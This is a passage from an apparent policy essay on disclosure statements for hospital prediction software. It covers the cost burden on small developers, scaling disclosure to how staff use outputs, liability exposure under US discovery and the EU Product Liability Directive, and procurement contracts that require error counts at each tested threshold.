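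Small developers have a stronger version of this complaint because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Writing down a decision costs little, but training a second model on a different target, or counting errors at five thresholds in each age group, costs more. Without a shared form, though, hospitals would still have questions. A developer selling to 40 hospitals might spend 60 hours preparing one standard statement, compared with 200 hours answering 40 different questionnaires at five hours each. A large company can employ people to answer questionnaires, so a common format may help its smaller competitors most. The EU also lets small companies provide the Annex IV file in a simplified form.

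Another way to limit the burden is to ask for less when less is at stake. Ibrahim and Hudson propose this for explanations, with the strictest demands on emergency triage and almost none on administrative software. Their example of a harmless tool is a model that predicts missed appointments. They expect its errors to cause, at worst, a minor scheduling problem or an unnecessary reminder. But the same errors harm patients more if a clinic uses the predictions to double-book. The length of a statement should therefore depend on what staff do with the output, not on whether the software counts as clinical or administrative.

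Legal risk is harder to deal with. If a patient died of sepsis that the invented hospital's alert had missed, the family's lawyer would quote the line about the nursing hours the board declined to fund. The hospital's own lawyer would probably have advised replacing that line with "after consulting clinical staff". A developer is also tempted to be vague, and may lose sales if it is candid while its competitors are not.

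Vague wording protects a hospital less than it might expect. In a US lawsuit, the family could usually obtain the board's minutes and emails anyway, and without a clear record, the hospital would find it harder to show that it had weighed the alternatives with reasonable care. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply.

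These rules penalise a company that hides a record, but they do little about one that never made a record or filled it with empty phrases. Buyers can do more, because a contract can require the number of missed cases and false alerts at each threshold the supplier tested, and can let the hospital reject an entry that leaves them out. A supplier has much less room to soften these counts than to soften its reasons, because the hospital will later check the counts against its own patients.
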